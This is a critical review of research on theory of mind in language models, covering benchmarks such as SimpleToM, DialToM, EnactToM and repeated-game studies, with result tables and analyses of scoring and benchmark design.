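Gu and colleagues consider the fixes fragile because the effective ones require the prompt writer to know already that awareness is the issue. Someone who asks a chatbot why a coworker behaved badly is unlikely to add a note about who knew what. The gains are also hard to interpret because the correct answers in SimpleToM don't vary. A hint about awareness might make a model better at working out what people know, or just more likely to assume that they know nothing, and either would raise its score.

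### Missing capacity or unused competence

If reminding a model of its own answer fixes its prediction, the model may have had the competence all along and not been using it. Saxena and colleagues call this hypothesis latent competence, as opposed to a limit on capacity. In October 2026, they published a comparison of several kinds of help on three small open models, to measure how much of the gap each closed.

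One was the reminder from SimpleToM. Another was a worked example: a behavior question from the same family of scenarios, shown with its correct answer. A third, which they call test-time training, used the same answered question differently. The model did not see it in the prompt. Instead, the researchers trained a small add-on to the model on it for three steps, asked the test question, and then reset the add-on before the next one. These are the percentages of correct answers on SimpleToM:

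| Help | Llama-3.1-8B: behavior | Llama-3.1-8B: judgment | Qwen-2.5-7B: behavior | Qwen-2.5-7B: judgment | GPT-oss-20B: behavior | GPT-oss-20B: judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 26.2 | 50.7 | 74.0 | 69.6 | 3.1 |
| Reminder | 63.2 | 34.0 | 62.0 | 85.4 | 74.8 | 17.6 |
| Worked example | 66.0 | 14.0 | 60.5 | 45.4 | 73.4 | 26.8 |
| Test-time training | 37.1 | 26.4 | 55.0 | 74.5 | 71.4 | 5.3 |
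| Reminder and training | 69.7 | 33.7 | 66.4 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 18.7 |

Most of the improvement for Llama and Qwen came from reminders. Combining reminders with training added another 1.3 to 5.5 points, averaged over all three kinds of question. Training on the text of a story without the answer had almost no effect, so the benefit of training came from the answers.

One worked example more than doubled Llama's behavior score but cut its judgment score by almost half. If the example had taught Llama to consider what people know, judgment should have improved too. Llama may have learned something narrower. In SimpleToM, the correct behavior is always for the character to carry on as if nothing were wrong, and a model can pick up that pattern from a single example without reasoning about what the character knows. GPT-oss-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, did improve on judgment,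 and it scored higher still (42.2%) when the example came from a different family of scenarios. Saxena and colleagues caution that their results don't separate this kind of answer habit from real use of the examples.

For the same reason, they don't treat recovery as proof that the model already had the knowledge. An answered example gives the model information, and a reminder at least identifies which fact matters. A better score shows only that ordinary testing underestimates what the model can achieve with help.

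The best evidence for a missing capacity comes from DynToM, a benchmark about how people's mental states change over five scenes. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the characters' correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in each scene. Qwen's overall accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.2%, Llama's from 19.7% to 22.0%, and GPT-oss-20B's from 13.0% to 14.5%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Even with the table, the models often couldn't say how the states were connected. So both hypotheses may be right, for different tasks. The gap also depends on the task. On OpenToM, a benchmark of longer stories, it was under 9 points for all three models, and on DynToM Qwen did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. These results don't establish which hypothesis is right for leading models, which are much larger than the ones in this study.

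The starting scores in the two studies disagree badly, even for models with the same name:

| Model and question | Gu and colleagues' score | Saxena and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mental state | 88.1 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, behavior | 38.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judgment | 54.6 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mental state | 76.4 | 83.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, behavior | 25.3 | 50.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, judgment | 23.4 | 74.0 |

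Neither paper explains the difference, but the most likely cause is how each study determined the model's answer. Gu and colleagues had the model write "(A)" or "(B)". Saxena and colleagues instead calculated how probable each option's wording was under the model and counted the more probable option as its answer. Each additional piece of a word lowers that probability, so this method tends to favor short options, and "Reasonable" is shorter than "Not reasonable". That could explain why Qwen's judgment score tripled but not why Llama's fell by half, so something else must be involved, perhaps the wording of the prompts or Gu and colleagues' use of a hosted "Turbo" version of Llama. Running both scoring methods on one copy of each model would largely settle the question.

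The disagreement matters because it is larger than most of the effects under study. With behavior and judgment averaged together, Llama's gap is about 42 points in one study and 72 in the other, while Qwen's is 52 in the first and 21 in the second. Both studies find a gap in both models, so the gap seems real, but its size in any one small model is uncertain.

### Forecasting a conversation

*DialToM*, from April 2026, uses real conversations instead of two-sentence stories, which critics could say are nothing like real life. The conversations are counseling sessions, emotional support chats, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. In the understanding task, a model reads an excerpt and picks the best of four descriptions of what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how far the speaker trusts the other person. In the forecasting task, the model gets a correct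 profile of those mental states, but not the conversation, and picks the continuation that best fits the profile from four options.

Guessing scores 25% on either task. These are the results for five of the 14 models, with the range over the three kinds of conversation:

| Model | Understanding (%) | Forecasting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.7–99.2 | 80.5–87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5–97.2 | 19.6–38.2 |
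| GPT-5 | 93.5–95.3 | 14.7–16.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.7–98.8 | 10.3–11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1–94.4 | 5.9–12.8 |

These results resemble SimpleToM's, with scores below chance on the harder task, but the cause may be different. Here the model has no hidden fact to confuse with what the speaker knows. The wrong continuations seem a more likely cause. GPT-4o generated them to closely resemble the right one, and they may match the profile better than the correct answer does. Replacing them with pieces of unrelated conversations raised GPT-5's score on the counseling items from 14.7% to 94.9%.

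The human checks also leave room for doubt. Professional verifiers found it much harder to confirm the correct continuation than to reject the wrong ones, and the researchers discarded two-thirds of the counseling items they had sent for checking. A professional counselor then got 20 out of 20 forecasting items right, and a co-author with experience in assessing such dialogues got 16. An expert can therefore do the task, but 20 items from one kind of conversation are weak evidence for a claim about all three. On the understanding task, ordinary readers scored between 24% and 32%, far below nearly every model, and when they were wrong they mostly chose the same wrong option. The verifiers did agree with the official answers on this task, but a test on which untrained people do no better than chance is a questionable measure of everyday social understanding.

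Withholding the conversation is the most artificial part of the design. The researchers did it so that models couldn't pick a continuation just because it stayed on topic. When they included the conversation in a smaller test of 100 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 27.9% to 65.0%. But GPT-5 reached only 22.5%, so the missing conversation can't fully explain its failure.

Gemini 3 Pro is the exception, and it shows that a language model can do this task. Its reasoning also helped weaker models. Mistral 24B, a small open model, scored 5.9% on the counseling items without help, 7.0% when it could read GPT-5's reasoning, and 60.0% when it could read Gemini's. The researchers first masked the answer letters, but the reasoning still describes the options and shows which one Gemini chose. Mistral may have learned how to reason from a profile to a reply, or it may have just recognized Gemini's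 choice. Google withdrew this version of Gemini in March 2026, so nobody can rerun the test on it.

### Choosing what a character does

In SimpleToM, the model reads the whole story, including the detail about the mold, and has to ignore what the character doesn't know. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, avoided this by giving each character in a simulation a separate memory. The model answered for one character at a time and had access only to what that character had seen or knew. They built 200 simulations with Concordia, a program in which language models play the characters and another model acts as game master, describing the results of their actions.

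Each simulation ends with an ambiguous remark. In one, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" The handle is broken, and the researchers varied who knew this. If only the listener knows, the question is a request, and the best reply is to explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know and each knows that the other knows, the speaker probably wants to find out whether there is still some way to open the window. The five versions of this kind had 40 simulations each, and the model chose the listener's next action from four options.

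Lombardi and Lenci report low accuracy in all five versions. Telling the listener what the speaker knew made no clear difference. The game master also did poorly. The same model that wrote its accounts of how an action affected the characters gave them average coherence ratings of at most 2.11 out of 5. The abstract refers to GPT-4, but the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller model, in November 2024.

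Lombardi and Lenci conclude that the model doesn't choose actions on the basis of beliefs, but the window example supports a weaker conclusion. A listener who knows that the handle is broken should usually say so, and one who doesn't know should try the window, whatever the speaker believes. The right action depends on what the speaker knows only in the version where each knows that the other knows about the handle. Low scores on the other versions suggest that the model had trouble connecting an indirect request to a sensible action, which is also a problem, but a different one. The researchers also didn't give people the same choices, so it is unclear how many would have picked the expected answers.

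These stories come closer to testing functional theory of mind than other written tests do, but they still fall short. At most, the model picks an action for a character in a prewritten scene, and SimpleToM and DialToM don't require even that. Its score doesn't depend on how a partner responds. The model has no partner to learn about over time and loses nothing by ignoring what it has learned, so there is no regret to measure.

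Gu and colleagues illustrate why prediction matters with an AI assistant that works for Matt, a professional athlete. The assistant has read that the burgers at Matt's usual restaurant contain a banned growth hormone. If it assumes that Matt has heard this too, it will predict that he'll refuse the burger, and it won't warn him. SimpleToM can detect that mistake, but not the failure of an assistant that correctly predicts Matt will eat the burger and still doesn't tell him.

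## Repeated games against simple partners

In a game, a model that predicts correctly but then chooses the wrong move loses points. Riemer's group tested models on three simple games, each played for 100 rounds against a program that followed one fixed rule. The prompt listed the payoffs and the game's history so far. Each model played at least 30 games.

Rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs given earlier. In the battle of the sexes, matching on one option gave the model 10 points and the partner 7, while matching on the other gave the model 7 and the partner 10.

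Some partners played the same move every round. Others copied the model's previous move in the battle of the sexes and the prisoner's dilemma, and played the move that beats it in rock-paper-scissors.

### Good predictions, poor play

These are the first results for rock-paper-scissors against one-move partners, with the trusting player's regret in the last column.

| Player | Correct predictions (%) | Regret per round | Regret if it had trusted its predictions |
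|---|---|---|---|
| Table-keeping program | 97.4 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8 | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2 | 0.973 | 0.056 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.542 | 0.050 |

Falcon 40B, like Llama-2 70B, gained almost nothing from its accurate predictions. Mixtral did better but still lost more than six times as much as the table-keeping program, which started with no knowledge of the payoffs.

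The instruction-tuned chat version of Llama-2 70B predicted worse than the base model but played slightly better. Riemer and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning favors interactive decisions over predicting what comes next in a text. The drop in prediction is clear, but the margins of error for the two models' regrets overlap, so the improvement in play may be due to chance.

### Telling the model what its partner will do

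One remedy is to have the model predict its partner's move before choosing its own. This method comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten-round games. In the battle of the sexes, people often take turns, so that each player gets their preferred outcome half the time. GPT-4 alternated with a turn-taking partner only when the prompt asked it to predict the partner's choice first.

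Riemer's group split the method into two prompts. The first asked for a prediction, and the second repeated it and asked which option was best. Mixtral's regret fell from 0.881 to 0.643 in rock-paper-scissors, from 2.518 to 2.082 in the battle of the sexes and from 2.365 to 1.098 in the prisoner's dilemma. (The starting figure for rock-paper-scissors is higher than in the table because the model had to write out an answer in a set format.) The predictions were right at least 92% of the time, and a player who acted on them would have lost less than 0.2 per round in any game.

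With Llama-3 70B, the researchers obtained the predictions in two ways, by asking for a written answer or by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each possible move. In all three games, the second method gave more accurate predictions, but the model played worse with them. In rock-paper-scissors, accuracy rose from 64% to 93% and regret from 0.256 to 0.378.

They then gave Llama-3 the partner's actual next move. They did not run this test on Mixtral. These are Llama-3's regrets per round against one-move partners, with a row for random choice that follows from the payoffs:

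| What the prompt contained | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and history | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| The same, plus the model's own written prediction | 0.256 | 1.613 | 0.550 |
| The same, plus the partner's true next move | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| True move, plus an instruction to maximize points | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| True move and instruction, without the history | 1.275 | 2.060 | 0.206 |
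| True move and instruction, without the payoffs | 0.103 | 0.883 | 0.241 |
| *Table-keeping program* | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |
| *Random choice* | 1.000 | 4.250 | 1.750 |

With the true move in the prompt, correct play has zero regret, so every point Llama-3 still lost came from choosing the wrong reply.

In these runs the moves had neutral labels, J, F and B, so Llama-3 had to work out from the payoffs which one beat which. In the row without the history, it knew the payoffs and the partner's next move but did worse than random choice. When it had the history but no payoffs, it did almost as well as the table-keeping program, probably by repeating moves that had won before. This suggests a weakness in reading payoffs, which would presumably lose Llama-3 just as many points against an opponent without a mind, such as the weather.

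The prisoner's dilemma results provide little evidence about whether models adapt to partners that always make the same move. Defecting earns more whether the partner always cooperates or always defects, so a model can choose the best move without adapting. The game therefore fails Riemer and colleagues' own check unless some partners react to the model's moves.

### Partners that react

Against a partner that always plays the move that beats your last one, you can win every round. If you have just played Rock, the partner will play Paper, so you play Scissors. The partner then plays Rock, and you play Paper. The table-keeping program learned this cycle well enough to reduce its regret to about 0.2. With every prompt the researchers tried, Llama-3, Mixtral and the stronger Mistral Large 2, also from 2024, had regrets of at least 0.9, about the same as choosing at random.

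Mistral Large 2 did much better against copying partners when the prompt included three worked examples of good reasoning. Its regret was 0.032 in the battle of the sexes and 0.417 in the prisoner's dilemma. But in one of the examples in the published sample prompt, the other player matches the model's last choice, which nearly reveals the partner's rule.

The researchers also tested one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1:

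| Game and partner | Correct predictions (%) | Regret per round | Table-keeping program's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, one move | 63.7 | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, beats last move | 38.6 | 0.906 | 0.224 |
| Battle of the sexes, one move | 97.2 | 0.126 | 0.211 |
| Battle of the sexes, copies last move | 94.5 | 0.045 | 0.468 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one move | 83.1 | 0.121 | 0.086 |
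| Prisoner's dilemma, copies last move | 88.9 | 4.789 | 0.248 |

The last regret value can't be right if the payoffs are as published. Against a copier, the best response earns 802 points over 100 rounds and the worst play earns 500, so regret can't exceed 3.02 per round. The researchers may have measured this result against 10 points per round, the highest payoff in the game. In that case, the model earned about 5.2 points per round, and its true regret was about 2.8.

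That would fit a model that nearly always defects, a strategy that earns 5.05 points per round against a copier. Near-constant defection would also explain the low regret against one-move partners, since defecting is always best against them. If so, the model played much the same way against both kinds of partner, although it predicted the copier's moves 89% of the time. In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, a player can do very well against a copier by sticking to its preferred option.

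In rock-paper-scissors against one-move partners, the model played better than it predicted. Riemer and colleagues call this pattern bizarre and unique, but their own tables show something similar in Llama-3. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3 predicted only 39% of moves correctly, yet its regret was just 0.213. The wording of the prediction question may partly explain this. The question included the move the model had just chosen, followed by a request for the other player's move. A model reasoning from that information may assume that the other player is trying to win and would have countered its move. Asking for the prediction without mentioning the model's own move would test this explanation.

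### Other explanations for the lost points

Some of the regret could come from how the researchers turned a model's output into a move. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and if a program samples from those probabilities, a model that gives the best move the highest probability will still sometimes play another. Mixtral's regret of 0.542 is what a player would get by choosing the winning move 64% of the time and splitting the rest evenly. Always taking the most probable move might have lowered its regret a lot. Sampling is a weaker explanation for Llama-2, because the researchers obtained its predictions in a similar way and those were almost always right. Its probabilities must have been much more spread out when it chose a move than when it predicted one.

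The models were also probably not mixing their moves deliberately to be unpredictable, at least if newer models are a guide. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six recent models in a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. An opponent fitted to a model's choices could earn between 16% and 56% more than it would in equilibrium. When the models had access to a randomizer, that gain fell below 14% for every model. Models are poor at randomizing on their own, so evenly spread moves are weak evidence of a strategy.

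The basic prompts also left the goal unclear. They listed the payoffs and asked which option the model chose, but didn't tell it to score as much as possible. Adding that instruction to the true-move prompt cut Llama-3's regret by 36% in rock-paper-scissors and 42% in the battle of the sexes, but only 9% in the prisoner's dilemma. The vague goal therefore accounts for a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

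Riemer and colleagues attribute most of the models' difficulty to long prompts, which include about 2,500 words of history by the last round. Having Llama-3 summarize the payoffs and history before choosing a move halved its regret in rock-paper-scissors but raised it in the battle of the sexes. Deleting the history improved play in the prisoner's dilemma but made it far worse in rock-paper-scissors. Prompt length may contribute to the difficulty, but it can't be the only problem, since shortening the prompt sometimes made play worse.

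The remaining explanation is that these models were weak. Better models in the study did lose less. When Mistral Large 2 predicted first, its regret against one-move partners in rock-paper-scissors fell to 0.126, close to the table-keeping program's. The study included no leading commercial models, so it can't show whether they had the same problem.

### Newer models

No study has repeated these exact experiments on the leading models of 2025 and 2026, but several come close. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of 15 programs and compared them with 411 people who had played the same programs. One program played, nine times out of ten, the move that beats its opponent's last move, so it was almost the same as the partner that none of Riemer's models could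 handle. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, then used an automated search to find short programs that predict each player's choices. The best simple program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks the opponent in more detail than the best one for people does. The researchers caution that a program may fit a player's choices without matching how the player makes them.

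The study mentioned earlier, in which GPT-5 did better than people, also used rock-paper-scissors. Sohail and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, so the model couldn't rely on what it had read about the game. GPT-5's scores rose as its opponents reasoned more deeply, while people's scores fell.

The same study retested the predict-first method on older models. In one game, the model was an employee deciding whether to work or shirk, against a programmed employer that anticipated its choices. Predicting first raised the average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8 for GPT-4.1, from 18.0 to 25.1 for DeepSeek and from 14.2 to 22.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, and Gemini did worse than chance, so the gains can't all have come from good predictions. Without the method, DeepSeek shirked in nearly 99% of rounds, so predicting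 first may have helped it mainly by making it less predictable. DeepSeek was also the only model tested with and without the method in rock-paper-scissors, where the method didn't raise its overall score.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found similarly mixed results in a two-option game of hide-and-seek. The seeker wins a point by matching the opponent's choice, and the hider wins one by avoiding it. They asked models to name the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. Against an opponent that reasons about how others learn, these steps raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by about 9 points per 50-round match, but made no clear difference to its score as seeker. Against an opponent that repeats a move after a win and switches after a loss, they lowered the score of Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, by around 30 points per match.

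The researchers also ran a test much like giving Llama-3 the true move. The programmed opponents keep an explicit estimate of what the other player will do, and the researchers put that estimate in GPT-5.4's prompt. GPT-5.4 picked the better option in 96.3% of 54 decisions when it had the true estimate, compared with 66.7% when it used its own guess. In a separate test, its guesses had about twice the error of always answering 50%. GPT-5.4 therefore had more trouble working out what the opponent expected than using that information.

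The contrast with Llama-3 is smaller than it looks, because a regret of 0.238 corresponds to choosing the winning move about 84% of the time, from three options instead of two. Xie and colleagues also note that GPT-5.4 could have applied a simple rule to the opponent's estimate without understanding beliefs. The 54 decisions came from only six matches.

Smaller open models still have trouble acting on what they know. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in several games, including repeated two-option games against opponents with a fixed strategy. They trained simple statistical models, called probes, to estimate the opponent's strategy from the network's internal activity. These estimates were more accurate than the answers the language models gave when asked, and playing the best reply to the probes'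 estimates would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. Putting the estimates in the prompt didn't consistently help. Part of the trouble was a preference for particular action letters, unrelated to the opponent.

The failure to play Paper against an opponent that always plays Rock therefore looks like a problem of weaker models, and the leading models of 2025 had largely overcome it in rock-paper-scissors. There is less evidence about games that reward cooperation. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament against classical strategies, and the models' lead grew with the number of rounds. But a lead is a poor measure of adaptation in this game, because a player who always defects never finishes behind an opponent that copies its previous move, yet earns far less than it could by cooperating.

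### An agent that estimates how deeply its partner reasons

Some researchers have tried to build in the adaptation rather than rely on models to adapt unaided. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start from a problem that good predictions alone don't solve. Two cars meet on a narrow road, and both drivers swerve to the same side of the road to avoid a collision. Each driver has thought about what the other will do but has assumed that the other isn't doing the same.

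The depths of reasoning described earlier are numbered from level 0, which is an agent that ignores its partner's reasoning. An agent at level 1 or 2 assumes that its partner is exactly one level below it. Two agents work well together if their levels differ by exactly one, because the higher-level agent is then right about its partner.

To test this, they built agents on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from December 2024, and had pairs of them play a 15-round game. In each round, both agents scored 5 points if they chose different options and nothing otherwise. Every game began with the two agents choosing the same option. When each agent could see only its partner's last choice, pairs one level apart scored the maximum of 75 points, and all other pairs scored zero. For example, two level-1 agents each expected the other to switch after they had chosen the same option, so neither switched.

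The adaptive agent simulates three versions of its partner, one for each level, and each version predicts the partner's next move. The agent tracks which versions predict correctly and bases its own move on the more reliable ones. Mu's group tried two rules for choosing which version to follow. One always follows the version with the fewest errors so far. The other picks a version at random, and a version's odds of being picked fall each time it is wrong.

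Both rules worked with partners at a fixed level, scoring between 70 and 75 points. When two adaptive agents played each other, the first rule scored zero and the second about 68. Two identical agents that always follow the best record can keep switching choices at the same moment, and a little randomness prevents this. The agents also did well at passing each other on a small grid and at cooking together in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*.

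Llama-3.3 reliably chose the right reply to a predicted move in this game. The experiment shows that developers can add a model of the partner as a separate component, which they could also inspect or remove. But ordinary code kept the record of the partner, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model can estimate its partner's depth of reasoning by itself.

The method is also most useful when the partner fits one of the three levels and there is only one good reply. With three options and more random play, many mismatched pairs scored above 50 points, and some matched pairs scored lower than mismatched ones. In *Overcooked*, the adaptive agents averaged 48 to 49 steps across a range of partners, about the same as the 49 steps taken by a conventional agent trained by reinforcement learning.

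## Joint tasks in which agents know different things

In the games described so far, players were mainly uncertain about what their partners would do. People who work together usually also know different facts, and part of their job is to figure out who needs which fact. *EnactToM*, from May 2026, tests this by having groups of AI agents do chores in a simulated house.

### How a household task works

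Each of the 300 tasks puts two or more agents, usually three, in a 3D model of a house. All the agents get the same general description of the goal, such as preparing the house for an inspection. Each agent also gets private facts, for example that a picture frame belongs on a particular cabinet, or that the agent can't enter the kitchen. Every task closes some rooms to some agents and limits how many messages they can send. More than half also limit who can message whom. The private facts aren't supposed to include advice on how to coordinate, so the agents have to work out whom to tell.

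A coding agent wrote each task, starting with a goal in a formal language and then adding a description and private facts to match. The goal has a physical part (the bowl is on the table) and usually a part about knowledge (agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows that the bowl is on the table). Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 each scored the task for quality, and both had to approve it. Agents then attempted the task with every private fact revealed to everyone. If they failed, the researchers threw the task out, because it was too hard for reasons unrelated to who knew what. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information.

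In the real test, the facts are private again, and the agents get twice as many turns and messages as in the shared version. They succeed if the house ends up in the right physical state. Afterwards, each agent answers questions drawn from the knowledge part of the goal, such as what agent 2 would report if asked whether cabinet 31 is open. These answers are scored separately from task success.

### One failed episode

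In one task, a picture frame has to go on the right kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knows that this is cabinet 43 but can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is on a stool in the closet but can't enter the closet. Agent 2 can go to both rooms but knows neither fact. The episode went like this:

1. In turns 1 to 4, agent 0 searched for the frame and a phone stand, moved between rooms and sent no messages.
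2. In turn 5, agent 1 told agent 2 to fetch the frame and put it on cabinet 40, which was a guess.
3. In turn 10, agent 2 put the frame on cabinet 40.
4. In turn 13, agent 1 used up its last message to confirm that everything was done.
5. In turn 16, agent 0 finally asked agent 2 to move the frame to cabinet 43, but the episode was about to end.

The researchers blame agent 0 for not foreseeing that agent 1 would guess. But good planning would have been enough for agent 0 to realize that someone else had to place the frame and would need to know where, without foreseeing anything about agent 1. Agent 1 made a different mistake. It didn't know which cabinet was right, but it gave an instruction instead of asking.

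### What the headline compares

*EnactToM* has a standard set of tasks and a hard set. The headline result is that on the hard set, all seven models scored 0.0% on tasks while averaging 45.0% on belief questions. These two figures measure different things. The 45.0% is an average over single runs, while the 0.0% counts only tasks that a model solved in all three of its runs. These are the single-run averages for both, in percent:

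| Model | Standard: tasks | Standard: beliefs | Hard: tasks | Hard: beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| *Average* | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

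The fair comparison on the hard set is therefore 5.2% against 45.0%, or 0.0% against 16.4% if both scores require three successes out of three. The gap is still large, but a model that succeeds this rarely on single runs is almost certain to score zero on the stricter measure. If Gemini-Pro had a 6.7% chance of success on every run, it would solve about one task in 3,400 three times in a row.

The results also rest on fewer tasks than the paper states. It reports 150 tasks per set, but Gemini-Pro solved 62.5% of the standard tasks at least once, and 62.5% of 150 is not a whole number. The percentages and margins of error fit 40 tasks per set, or 120 runs per model. Gemini-Pro's 6.7% is then eight successes. All seven models together had 44 successes in 840 runs, and a model solved the same hard task more than once in only two cases. The successes look like luck, which supports the researchers'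 view that the models couldn't coordinate reliably. Still, a model that reliably solved as many as 7% of such tasks could easily score zero on a sample of 40. For the last three models in the table, the researchers counted missing runs as failures.

The way the researchers built the hard set probably matters more. The coding agent used earlier tasks as examples when it wrote new ones, and current models had failed 80% of these examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. According to an appendix, a new task was accepted only if the target model failed it with private facts and passed it with shared ones. The belief questions were not filtered this way, so models could do better on them than on the tasks even if the two were equally hard before the filtering.

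The standard set, where this selection was a little weaker, shows no overall gap. Gemini-Flash and Gemini-Pro did better on tasks than on belief questions, GPT-5.4 did equally well on both, and o3 showed the headline gap, doing better on belief questions than on tasks.

Every model did better on belief questions in the hard set than in the standard one, and Gemini-Pro's score more than doubled. Using slightly more failed examples shouldn't make belief questions easier, and the paper doesn't explain the change. One possible reason is that models can answer "unknown". If messages don't get through, a partner often won't know the fact in question, so "unknown" may be an easy answer to get right. The answer format also makes it hard to judge a score of 45%, because a question about whether a cabinet is open has few possible answers besides true, false and unknown.

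The hard set still shows that models that can do the chores when facts are shared mostly fail when the facts are private, but not that they understand their partners nine times better than they act on that understanding. Several of these models now have successors, and a rerun would be cheap. Running all 300 tasks three times would cost about $230 at the published cost of about 26 cents per run for GPT-5.4, the most expensive model tested.

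### What else could explain the failures

The researchers read 40 failed episodes and attributed 37 of them to coordination breakdowns. In seven, an agent held back a fact until its partner had already acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did something without making sure that the teammate who needed to know found out. In four, agents wasted scarce messages. In the rest, agents asked partners to do things they couldn't do, or private goals got in the way of the shared one.

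Some of the published examples have simpler explanations than poor theory of mind. In one, an agent opens a fridge and never tells the others. A missing bottle more likely caused the failure, because success depends only on the physical state of the house, the fridge was open, and in its last message the agent mentions that the team still has to find a bottle. In another, an agent fails to read an error message. It messages a partner it can't reach, gets an error that names the only partner it can reach, and later tries the unreachable one again. In a third, two agents begin by telling each other that their private goals conflict with the shared goal. The researchers count this as poor theory of mind because it gives up a strategic advantage, but honest colleagues might well do the same.

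The check with shared facts rules out one alternative, that the agents simply can't find or move the objects. But sharing all the facts also removes the need to communicate, to ration messages and to remember who knows what. Failure with private facts could come from any of these. When the researchers allowed the private facts to include coordination advice, such as which partner to ask and whom to tell afterwards, average success rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Deciding whom to tell is evidently part of the difficulty, but more than half of the runs failed even with this help. (The comparison is rough, because changing the rule also changed which tasks got in.)

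*ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from failures in multi-agent systems, cites the 0% result but doesn't treat every coordination failure as a theory-of-mind failure, since some come from communication protocols, tool use or system design.

### Acting on what a teammate has seen

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) avoids much of this problem by reducing the task to a single decision. In this text game, first released in March 2026, the model and its teammate B play against C and D. The prompt describes who puts which object in which container and who leaves the room, then names a player who will have to say what is in one of the containers. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can pass without penalty, or take a half-point penalty to ask another player about a container or tell another player what is in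 one.

If B saw an apple go into the bag and left before someone swapped it for a ball, the model should tell B about the ball. If B stayed in the room, or if nothing changed after B left, telling B is unnecessary and loses half a point. If the model itself left the room while others stayed, it should ask B before answering.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people. The people did well on every kind of scenario. When models had to choose without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some newer ones matched people at acting on what a teammate knew, but none was clearly better than chance at acting on the possibility that its own information was out of date. With written reasoning, the best models did almost perfectly on every kind of scenario.

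Two further tests help to locate the failures. In one, Ackerman asked the models about players' knowledge and beliefs in words. In the other, a list of what each player knew or believed replaced the story. These are average scores for the more capable models without written reasoning, in percent. The set of models differs slightly between columns:

| What the model has to track | Answering in words | Acting on the story | Acting on the list |
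|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its own information is current | 61.5 | 53.2 | 91.9 |
| Whether its teammate knows the contents | 95.0 | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 99.7 | 64.3 | 97.4 |

The 99.7% covers only scenarios in which the teammate's belief was false, so the bottom row is weaker evidence of a gap between literal and functional theory of mind than it looks. Most of the mistakes in acting came from telling teammates things they already believed correctly. A model that told B whenever B had left the room would score 100% in the middle row and 50% in the bottom one. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to that, with 98.3% and 60.0%. It may have tracked only whether B was in the room, or it may just have tended to share information. GPT-5.2-chat scored 98.3% on both, so at least one model could act on B's actual belief without writing out its reasoning.

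In the top row, the models both answer and act badly, so this is a different problem from knowing something and failing to use it. The "correct" action is also debatable. Asking B guarantees a net half point, while passing earns a full point if the object hasn't moved. Passing is therefore better for a player who thinks the object probably stayed put, and the prompt doesn't say how often objects move. DeepSeek-R1 made this argument in one of its "wrong" answers. The verbal question avoids this problem because it is only about whether the model knows the contents for certain. The models' poor answers to it are therefore better evidence than their actions of a blind spot about their own knowledge.

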